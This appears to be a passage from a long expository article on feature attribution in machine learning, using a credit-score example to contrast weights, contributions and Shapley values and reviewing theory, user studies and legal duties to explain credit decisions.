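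Under this definition, a method is an attribution method whether it returns the credit formula's weights (3 and −40), the first applicant's contributions (30 and 40), or 7 for every feature of every model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau explain that a score far above zero means the feature is important for the prediction, but this leaves "important" undefined.

Such a broad definition helps in proving theorems about many methods at once, but someone who wants to show an applicant two numbers needs a narrower one.

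### Seven things to settle

A model can have several outputs to explain. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores at least 300. The contributions to the first applicant's score are 30 and 40, but if we explain the decision instead (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. Either contribution alone would lift the average applicant's score from 280 to above 300, so the two features are interchangeable for the decision.

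Attributions also depend on the list of features. If the lender counts missed card payments and missed phone bills separately, and the average applicant has equal numbers of each, the 40 points for a clean record become 20 and 20. Income then ranks first with 30, although nobody's score has changed.

Contributions depend on the reference, and leaving it out leads to a contradiction, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove with a model that ignores its input. If a lender gives everyone 200 points, no feature affects the score, so every feature should get a contribution of zero. But without a reference, the contributions would have to sum to the whole prediction of 200.

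The definition also has to state what value an absent feature takes, since this can determine whether a feature the model doesn't use gets any credit. It also needs a rule for dividing the effect of an interaction among the features involved. The original formula has no interactions, but suppose the lender adds a bonus of 20 points for anyone who earns more than 45 thousand and has a clean record. The first applicant now scores 370, 90 above the average applicant. She gets the bonus because of her income and record together, and Shapley values credit half of it to each, so their contributions become 40 and 50.

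A definition also has to state the unit of the contributions and what they add up to. A website could show the original contributions of 30 and 40 points as 43% and 57%. Someone only 7 points above average, with contributions of 3 and 4 points, would see the same percentages.

Finally, a definition has to state whether the numbers describe the model, the data or the world. "Her clean record contributed 40 points" is true of the lender's formula even if the formula is bad at predicting who repays. A claim about the data would need evidence that past borrowers who missed payments defaulted more often, which is the concern behind the statistical association property. A claim about the world would need evidence that missing a payment makes someone more likely to default later.

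| What to settle | Entry for the credit score |
|---|---|
| Output | The score, not the decision |
| Features | Income in thousands; number of missed payments |
| Reference | The average applicant: income 40, one missed payment, score 280 |
| Absence | An absent feature takes the average applicant's value |
| Interactions | Features share a joint effect equally |
| Unit and sum | Points; the contributions sum to the score minus 280 |
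| Subject of the claim | The lender's formula |

A feature's contribution is the number of points it adds to an applicant's score under the lender's formula, compared with an average applicant who earns 40 thousand, has missed one payment and scores 280. Absent features take the average applicant's values, and features share joint effects equally, so the contributions sum to the applicant's score minus 280.

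That is too long for a website, but anyone who has the formula can use it to check the 30 and the 40. A weight is easier to define because it doesn't require a reference, a meaning of absence or a sharing rule. For a model with curves or interactions, though, we have to state the input at which we measure the response and how far we change the feature.

### A checklist for published studies

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that studies using additive attributions should report. Five largely overlap with the table: the model and its output, the features, the reference, the meaning of absence, and the path or feature orders. The item on features also includes how the researchers processed the scores for display, for example by dropping the signs or hiding small values.

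The other five concern the calculation and the evidence:

- which axioms the method satisfies
- how much approximation and randomness the calculation involves
- whether the scores pass a sanity check
- how they do on a measure of faithfulness or stability
- which known failures could occur in this setting

A typical sanity check replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones. If the scores hardly change, they can't contain much information about what the model learned.

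Such a report can be short. In one example, the model is an ensemble of boosted trees that predicts the probability of default from 14 features, and the reference is a sample of 1,000 training cases. The Shapley values are exact, so there is no sampling error to report. Their cosine similarity with the values from a randomised model is below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same proportions. The entry for known failures includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

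These additions matter because a clear definition doesn't guarantee a correct calculation. With only 20 steps, integrated gradients gave contributions for the plot of land that summed to 1.08 instead of 1. But the test has to suit the quantity. Infidelity, one of the suggested measures, adds noise to the input and compares the change in output with the change calculated from the scores. If the noise adds 1 thousand to income, the credit score rises by 3, which matches the weight. The contribution of 30 fails this test if we treat it as an effect per unit, although it is a correct contribution.

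The checklist has no separate entry for whether a claim concerns the model, the data or the world. Sarpong and Commey cover this under failures, where they list misreadings they found in applied papers. One is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. For the first applicant's income, this would mean 30 points per thousand instead of 3. They add that no standard attribution supports such a statement without strong assumptions about how the data arose. This goes too far, because a linear model's weight supports exactly that statement about the prediction, and the formula is enough to confirm it.

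Sarpong and Commey also describe a study by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Before treating such a result as a disagreement, Sarpong and Commey would check that the methods explain the same output with the same features, then compare the methods' references and definitions of an absent feature, then measure the approximation errors. Many disagreements would probably disappear at the first two steps, just as a weight of 3 doesn't conflict with a contribution of 30. The checklist is their proposal, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard.

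### How much the axioms determine

Requiring certain properties also narrows the bare definition. Taimeskhanov and Garreau examine three that Sundararajan and colleagues used for integrated gradients: completeness, sensitivity and linearity. These closely match the efficiency, dummy and additivity axioms for Shapley values, but they apply directly to the model, and linearity also requires that doubling a model doubles its scores.

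If a model depends on only one feature, the first two properties mean that feature must get the whole change in output. A linear model is a sum of such models, so with linearity the only possible score for each feature is weight × (value − reference value), which is the formula for a contribution.

For a smooth curved model, they split the output into a straight part, which uses the slopes at some chosen input, and a remainder. Every method with the three properties then gives

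score = slope × (value − reference value) + score from the remainder

Such scores have been described as close to gradient × input, but the formula matches it only when the reference is zero. If all features run from 0 to 1, the scores from the remainder have a total size of at most L × d × M / 2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. A linear model has no curvature, so its remainder is zero.

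For the plot of land worth a²b, with both features at 1 and a reference of 0, gradient × input gives scores of 2 and 1, while the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. The theorem allows a gap of about 6.5 between the two sets of scores, although the value of the plot rises only from 0 to 1. Methods can therefore differ widely on a strongly curved model and still satisfy the theorem.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive, partly because natural changes to them cause contradictions. For example, suppose we change sensitivity so that a feature must score 0 whenever it has no effect near the input, even if it has an effect elsewhere. In the earlier model, whose output rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat, small changes to x have no effect at x = 2, so x must score 0 there. But completeness with a reference of 0 requires a score of 1.

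### Building attributions from boxes

They therefore keep only linearity and start from the simplest models they can find. An indicator function outputs 1 if every feature lies within a given range, and 0 otherwise. With two features, the ranges form a rectangle, so we can call such a model a box. The construction has three steps:

1. Decide what score a single box gives to each feature.
2. Approximate the model with many small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output at that place, and add up their scores.
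3. Make the boxes smaller and smaller until the totals settle on a limit.

The last step requires that two models with nearly equal outputs everywhere also get nearly equal attribution scores. This excludes slopes as attribution scores, because a tiny, rapid ripple in the income curve would hardly change anyone's credit score but could make the slope at 50 thousand very steep.

Each feature's score is therefore a weighted total of the model's outputs over all possible inputs. The score we choose for a single box determines which inputs count and by how much.

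Two corollaries apply this to linear models that have no constant term and whose features run from 0 to 1. The credit formula takes this form if we assume that income runs from 10 to 110 thousand and missed payments from zero to five, rescale both, and drop the constant. It becomes 300 × income − 200 × missed payments, and the first applicant's values are 0.4 and 0.

| Score that a box gives to a feature | Result for a linear model | Income | Missed payments |
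|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the length of its range for that feature, if it covers zero for all others | Coefficient | 300 | −200 |
| 1 if it covers the applicant's value for that feature and zero for all others | Coefficient × value | 120 | 0 |

With the upper rule, income's score is twice the average output over all incomes for someone with no missed payments. That average is 150, so the score is 300, which is income's coefficient. With the lower rule, income's score is the output for someone with the applicant's income and no missed payments, which is 300 × 0.4 = 120. The framework can therefore produce either a weight or the weight times the input's value from the same model, depending on the rule for scoring a box.

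Neither rule gives 30 and 40, because both set the other features to zero. A different rule gives these contributions. A box's score for income starts at 0, gains 1 if the box covers the applicant's income combined with the average applicant's payment record, and loses 1 if it covers the average applicant. Income's score is then the difference between the model's outputs at those two inputs, which is 30. The same rule gives 40 for missed payments, and the constant cancels. Under the lower rule in the table, keeping the constant of 230 would give income 350 points and missed payments 230, because each score would include the whole constant.

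Taimeskhanov and Garreau introduce their method with another rule, which averages the output over all values of the other features. For our applicant, it gives 250 for income and 380 for missed payments, which sum to 630, although her score is 350. These numbers are the heights of partial dependence plots, a common way to graph a feature's average effect, and not additive contributions.

The framework usefully makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to make it. Boxes can also involve interactions between features. A box that covers only part of the range of both features outputs 1 only if both conditions hold, like the lender who requires both a steady job and savings. We then have to decide how much of that 1 belongs to each feature, which is the same problem of sharing interactions.

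Researchers testing attribution methods also have to choose what counts as a correct answer for a linear model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau measure recall, the proportion of features with large weights that also get large scores. They also mention other researchers' requirement that a global score equal the squared weight, which would give 9 and 1,600 for the original credit formula. A method could compute contributions correctly and still fail either test.

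### What a contribution can't reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues asked what someone can infer about a model from complete and linear attributions, such as SHAP values and integrated gradients. They call attributions linear if, in an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own curve. The answer depends on what the person wants to know about the model. The first applicant, for example, might want to know whether earning a little more would raise her score.

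Suppose her lender uses a separate curve for income, and she earns 50 thousand against a reference of 40. Her income contribution is the height of the curve at 50 minus its height at 40. These four curves show how little it reveals about small changes:

| Points per thousand from 40 to 45 | Points per thousand from 45 to 55 | Income contribution at 50 | Effect of 1 thousand more |
|---|---|---|---|
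| +3 | +3 | +30 | +3 |
| +9 | −3 | +30 | −3 |
| +6 | 0 | +30 | 0 |
| −9 | +3 | −30 | +3 |

A feature can have a contribution of +30 whether the model's output rises, falls or stays the same as the feature increases near the input. The top and bottom rows have the same slope at 50 but opposite contributions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any contribution, some model has both.

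The proof assumes that part of the reference lies outside the range of changes in question, as 40 does if we ask about incomes from 45 to 55. It also assumes that the lender's possible models are flexible enough to behave in any given way inside that range and follow other straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition.

Suppose the applicant has only her contribution of +30 and guesses "rise" with probability p. She is right with probability p if her lender uses the curve in the top row, and with probability 1 − p if it uses the one below. These always sum to 1, as they would if she ignored the contribution and tossed a coin. This is a simple case of the impossibility theorem, by which no rule for reading such attributions beats random guessing in the worst case.

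The same holds for deciding whether a model is sensitive to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A Shapley value near zero doesn't guarantee that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues that took values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case, because a worst-case theorem might matter little in practice if real models rarely behaved like the curves in the table. In a family of simple polynomial models, under a condition on the reference, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time.

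They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they tested whether the scores could predict the direction of the effect on the output or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Slopes and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

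These tests use contributions as local weights. The results are good evidence against using them that way, but they don't make the contribution of +30 wrong. In each of the top three rows, the applicant scores 30 points more than someone who earns 40 thousand and is otherwise the same. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the theorem as showing that no method can have a few desirable properties at once. Completeness and linearity are compatible, and SHAP has both.

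Bilodeau and colleagues also cite Srinivas and Fleuret's result that, for piecewise linear models, no complete attribution can depend on the weights alone. The top and bottom rows illustrate why, since the weight at 50 is 3 in both but the contributions differ by 60.

The impossibility theorem does not apply in some cases. If we know that the model is linear, we can recover the weight from a contribution, as before. For a small enough change, the slope reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, we can run the model on altered inputs.

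Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when there is a limit on how steep the model can be. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least 92% and never give a false positive. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features and a detection probability above 90%. For one applicant and one feature, though, running the model again takes little compute. A lender that wants to tell her how another thousand of income would change the output should enter 51 instead of 50 and report the difference.

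### How often researchers define what they explain

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that researchers have developed explainability methods before deciding what the methods are for. They collected 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences and had a language model answer 20 yes/no questions about each. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve.

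The 11% figure is rough. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the error rate may be as large as the figure itself. Only 18% of the papers were about feature attribution or saliency maps, so the share among attribution papers could also be different. Still, Moshkovitz and colleagues say that feature-based explanations have no agreed formal definition, and the literature uses "importance" and "contribution" in many senses, which supports their claim. An attribution paper can give an exact formula for its scores without defining the question the scores are meant to answer.

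They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, used by 24 people, who named 16 techniques. More than half of the respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research. About a quarter didn't know how to choose a method's parameters. In LIME, for example, the user must set how quickly an altered input's influence falls with its distance from the original, but the method doesn't specify what the explanation measures at each setting. And 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, which is hard to do without knowing what the explanation should measure.

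Weber, Johs and colleagues (2024), in *XAI is in trouble*, similarly list a lack of "definitional cohesion, precision, and adoption" among the field's four main problems, alongside disputes about its scope, doubtful motivations and inconsistent evaluation. They suggest that these problems arise from the difficulty of working across disciplines and from insufficient scientific rigour. Marques-Silva, one of the four authors, has also criticised SHAP, and that criticism depends on what it means for a feature to have no influence.

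### Whether definitions should come first

It is reasonable to argue that the methods should mature before anyone defines attribution. Deep learning advanced rapidly while its theory lagged behind, and early definitions could preserve the assumptions of methods that researchers ought to abandon. Quick experiments can also help people now. In the survey, 44% of respondents said explanations had helped them significantly and 32% said moderately, although people who found them useful may have been more willing to take part.

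Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could see predictions becoming more accurate. Explanation methods have no comparable measure, so more methods may only add to the confusion. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, is more lenient toward individual papers. He attributes some of the problems to the "growing pains of a nascent field" and admits that his group's own papers don't always meet the proposed criteria.

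*Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) argues that formal definitions miss the human side of a good explanation. This objection is fair against a formula meant to define good explanations in general, but weaker against a definition of one number, which can be exact even if nobody has yet found the best way to present that number. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't insist on pure mathematics either, as long as researchers specify what they are explaining and to whom.

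People do not all have to agree on one definition. Haufe and colleagues, in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), want researchers to define each problem formally before designing a method, and expect this to produce different standards of correctness for different uses. The lender could follow that advice with its existing formula. A developer, a refused applicant and a regulator could each get a different correct answer from it, as long as the lender states which question each answer addresses.

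## How people read weights, contributions and similar cases

A lender can define feature contributions exactly and still mislead an applicant who sees them. Only user studies can show what people take the numbers to mean, and the results of these studies are hard to compare because researchers often don't distinguish importance from contribution. For example, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of such studies, describes local feature importance as the "contribution (or importance)" of each feature to a prediction.

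### Four kinds of explanation compared

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four types of explanation with no explanation: feature importance, feature contribution, nearest neighbours and counterfactuals. Participants predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about trees. The main experiments had 782 participants for reoffending and 561 for trees, or about 156 and 112 per condition if the groups were equal.

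Each participant judged 32 cases. They made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and then made a final prediction. The model was confident about some cases and not about others. At the end, participants answered factual questions about the model and rated how well they understood it.

Wang and Yin judged each explanation by whether it helped people understand the model, notice when the model was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree, which means accepting its correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones.

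Many of the explanations met none of these criteria on the tree task. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that contributions met more of them than the other explanations did on the reoffending task. Counterfactuals, which supposedly resemble how people explain decisions to each other, did not seem to help people calibrate their trust. A journal extension, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, covers three experiments and adds a more complex model. Contributions kept their advantage on the familiar task with that model.

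This is the best evidence for showing people contributions rather than importance scores, but it supports doing so only for subjects they know something about. Someone with views about reoffending can check whether each contribution points in a plausible direction, which may be why the familiar task went better. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation. A loan applicant may know her own finances well but little about credit scoring, so it isn't obvious which of the two groups she resembles.

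In other experiments, similar cases helped people more than feature-based explanations did. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature-based explanations led people to rely on incorrect predictions and didn't improve their decisions compared with working alone. Example-based explanations reduced this overreliance, and people who used the AI with them did better than either people or the AI alone. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* describes an experiment on mushroom picking, where a wrong decision can be fatal. Nearest-neighbour examples improved decisions more than attribution maps did, although the effects varied between mushrooms.

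These results don't contradict the advantage that Wang and Yin found for contributions, because the studies measured different things. People can learn from an explanation how a model works without getting better at deciding when to overrule it.

Better decisions don't prove that people understood an explanation either. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Some saw two similar texts, some saw highlights on the words that LIME scored highly, and some saw highlights on random words. All three displays reliably improved performance, so the improvement with LIME isn't enough to show that people made good use of its scores.

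The evidence for counterfactuals has also weakened. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, counterfactuals that give a single changed value, counterfactuals that give a range of values, and no explanation. It did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found for single-value counterfactuals.

### Importance scores and signed contributions

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people reason with such scores by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud while they guessed models' predictions. One model classified wines from five features, including alcohol, sulphates and acidity. Each student used two of three displays, with ten trials for each. One display had no explanation, one had signed contributions, and one had "importance" scores.

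The importance scores in this study were the same contributions with every negative number replaced by zero, not global weights. Suppose the lender did this for an applicant with an income of 60 thousand and two missed payments. Her contributions relative to the average applicant are +60 and −40, so she scores 300, 20 points above average. The importance display would show 60 and 0. She might conclude that her missed payments made no difference, and she couldn't work out the 20 points from the display.

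Everyone who saw signed contributions eventually added up the bars on each side, though some took shortcuts, such as looking only at the longest bars or counting how many pointed each way.

The students who saw importance scores used three strategies. Some picked out the highest-scoring features and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values for those features. This was in effect case-based reasoning, with the importance scores as similarity weights. Others guessed the missing signs from experience and then added up the scores. A third group looked for patterns in the scores alone, for example by choosing the first type whenever acidity scored higher than alcohol. Rawshan and colleagues call this third strategy flawed because it ignores the values of the features. Some students became confused and ignored the explanation.

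This suggests that people want a direction for each score and will invent one if the display doesn't show one. But 20 students are too few to show how common each strategy is among loan applicants.

Adding up signed bars can also mislead. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 300, and refuses an applicant who earns 45 thousand, has missed one payment and scores 295. Compared with the average applicant, her income contributes +15 and her payment record contributes 0. No bar on her chart is negative, because the average applicant, who scores 280, would also be refused. Compared with the average approved applicant, who earns 60 thousand and has no missed payments, her income contributes −45 and her payment record contributes −40.

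Training in data science doesn't prevent misreadings. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used SHAP and a tool for additive models, observing 11 at work and surveying 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Collaris and colleagues later surveyed 34 data scientists about what they expected local feature importance to mean, and found that these expectations did not always match the assumptions behind the methods.

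The sign of a contribution can be confusing, because a positive number may mean that a feature supports the model's prediction or that it supports the outcome the user wants. If a lender explains a refusal, a low income could appear as a positive number because it supports the refusal. In 2022, Hadash and colleagues tested different wordings in explanations of loan decisions and music recommendations. Participants found contributions easier to understand when they referred to the desirable outcome, even if the prediction was negative. Adding a verbal label, such as one saying that a feature raises eligibility by 5%, removed this difference, and positive labels worked better than negative ones.

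People also use explanations to answer questions about changes to the inputs. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants who saw explanations answered questions about global importance and the effects of such changes better than participants who saw only predictions. The explanations contained only factual information, so participants worked out the effects of changes for themselves.

They were right often enough to improve their scores, but this won't work for every model. In the earlier example, the curve for income fell near the applicant's income even though her income's contribution was positive. If people are going to draw conclusions about changes anyway, it is safer to tell them the effect of a change directly.

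### Similar cases with feature information

A retrieved case doesn't show how much each feature contributed, so several groups have tried adding information about features. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, tested this with a system that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Their 89 participants each saw 12 predictions, explained in one of four ways:

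- the most similar past case alone
- that case with a table of similarities and differences
- that case with the same comparison in words
- that case with the most similar case on the other side of the limit

Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how good and how convincing it was, and for whether they would trust the system in future. The last display did worst, scoring about 0.4 points below the table for goodness and 0.3 points below it for trust. Neither the table nor the text was significantly better than the case alone, so the study gives little support for adding a comparison of features.

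However, these ratings don't test understanding. About half of the predictions were wrong, and nobody told the participants which ones, so a display that lowers trust isn't obviously worse. The opposite case may have reminded people that the prediction could easily have gone the other way. The sample was also unusual, since 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Gates and colleagues suggest that experts in a harder subject might make better use of the opposite case.

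Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 participants a network's image classifications. Each classification came with a similar training image, with or without boxes around the matching regions that influenced the classification. Participants rated how correct each label seemed on a five-point scale, for 24 misclassifications and 8 correct classifications.

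Their first significant result is that highlighted images from one set had a higher average rating (1.93) than highlighted images from another set (1.77). Since the images were different, we can infer little from this about the effect of highlighting.

A later analysis of ambiguous images is more relevant. One image showed a pie decorated with lemons, and the network had labelled it "lemon". For the four ambiguous images in one set, boxes raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04. The difference is small, and its p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the data.

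Kenny and colleagues conclude that highlighting helps people judge ambiguous classifications. That is plausible for the pie, since the box shows that the network was responding to real lemons. But the highlighting made officially wrong labels seem more correct, which could be harmful where the label matters. The boxes also show only where the evidence came from, not how much each region contributed.

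Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, used feature information to choose the cases but did not show that information to users. Their 98 participants judged whether a network had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. One group saw three training images chosen by an ordinary nearest-neighbour method. For the other group, the system used LIME and SAGE to identify regions typical of each digit, then chose training images that closely matched the typical digit in those regions.

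| Measure | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong readings (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right readings (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of accurate judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per image | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Feature-guided examples helped people notice errors without making them doubt correct readings. The examples did not significantly change people's trust in the system or how helpful they found the explanations. Ford and Keane would have missed the benefit if they had asked only for opinions, as in the pub study.

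The chosen images were further from the new image than ordinary neighbours were, but closer to the typical digit. The formula for ranking them doesn't include the new image, so if the system applies it to every training image of a digit, as the paper describes at one point, everyone sees the same three examples for that digit. In that case, the study is evidence for showing typical cases rather than similar ones. It also used only one dataset of clean, centred digits, and people can't compare loan files by eye as they can shapes.

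For tables of numbers, estate agents and property valuers offer a better model. They start from the price of a similar house and adjust it for each difference. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method for explaining predictions. Suppose a similar house is worth $500,000, and the house in question is 500 square feet larger and 3 miles further from the centre. At $20,000 per thousand square feet and −$5,000 per mile, the adjustments are +$10,000 and −$15,000, which give $495,000. The paper gets $505,000 from the same numbers because of a sign error.

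These adjustments are contributions, with the similar house as the reference. A lender might start its explanation with a past applicant who earned 50 thousand, had missed one payment and scored 310. Our first applicant has the same income but no missed payments, which adds 40 points and brings her score to 350.

For curved models, the method moves from the similar case to the new one in small steps, tracking the model's predictions. It favours paths on which each feature changes once and the prediction moves steadily in one direction. In user studies, participants made more accurate estimates with this version than with unadjusted cases, linear regression or fixed adjustments per unit. But as with integrated gradients, how the change in prediction is divided among the features can depend on the path, and Zhang and colleagues choose theirs partly because it is easy to follow.

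### Legal duties to give reasons

The law limits what a lender can show. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons. Under its official commentary, a lender using a scoring system can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below those who just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Both are contributions with a stated reference, though for the refused applicant with 295 points only the first would produce a reason. A global weight can't satisfy this duty, because it would give missed payments as the main reason even to someone who had never missed one. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025,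 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a complex formula alone isn't enough and that people must be able to understand how the company used their data. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could suffice. A global weight alone would therefore fall short, but in a linear model the lender can use it to calculate those changes. The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions, including ones based on credit scoring, and a list of weights would not provide that explanation. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's high-risk rules, so lenders need to check when each duty takes effect.

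### Wording for the credit score

The next table gives a correct sentence for each kind of information about the first applicant, who earns 50 thousand, has no missed payments and scores 350.

| Information | Sentence for the applicant | What she can't conclude from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | "For every applicant, each extra thousand of income adds 3 points and each missed payment takes off 40." | That her own payment record lowered her score |
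| Contribution | "Compared with an average applicant, who earns 40 thousand, has missed one payment and scores 280, your income adds 30 points and your clean record adds 40." | That another thousand of income would add 30 points |
| Small change | "If you earned 51 thousand instead of 50 and nothing else changed, your score would be 353 instead of 350." | That her income accounts for only 3 points of her lead over the average applicant |
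| Similar case | "A past applicant who earned 48 thousand and had no missed payments scored 344 under the same formula." | How many points came from income and how many from the payment record |

All four sentences describe the lender's formula, not her chances of repaying.

Some advice about the wording follows from the mathematics alone. The sentence about contributions has to name the reference, since another reference could reverse their signs. It also has to keep negative contributions, or the numbers won't add up to the gap. For a model with curves or interactions, the lender should rerun the model to find the small change instead of quoting one weight. If the lender shows a similar case, it can explain the remaining difference. For example, she earns 2 thousand more than the past applicant, which adds 6 points to his 344.

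Other advice depends on experimental evidence of varying strength. Wang and Yin's experiments support showing contributions rather than importance scores to people who know the subject. Hadash and colleagues' results support describing each contribution by its effect on the outcome the applicant wants, such as "adds 40 points towards approval" rather than "reduces the risk of refusal". The evidence for choosing typical cases to help people catch errors comes from one study of handwritten digits. The evidence against showing a case with the opposite outcome is weaker still, because it comes from ratings by a mostly technical group.

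In the experiments on cases and on Wang and Yin's four explanations, people judged drinkers, digits, defendants and trees, but not decisions about themselves. A lender should therefore test its wording on applicants. It could show them the sentence about contributions and ask how much another thousand of income would add to the score. Anyone who answers 30 has mistaken the contribution for a weight.
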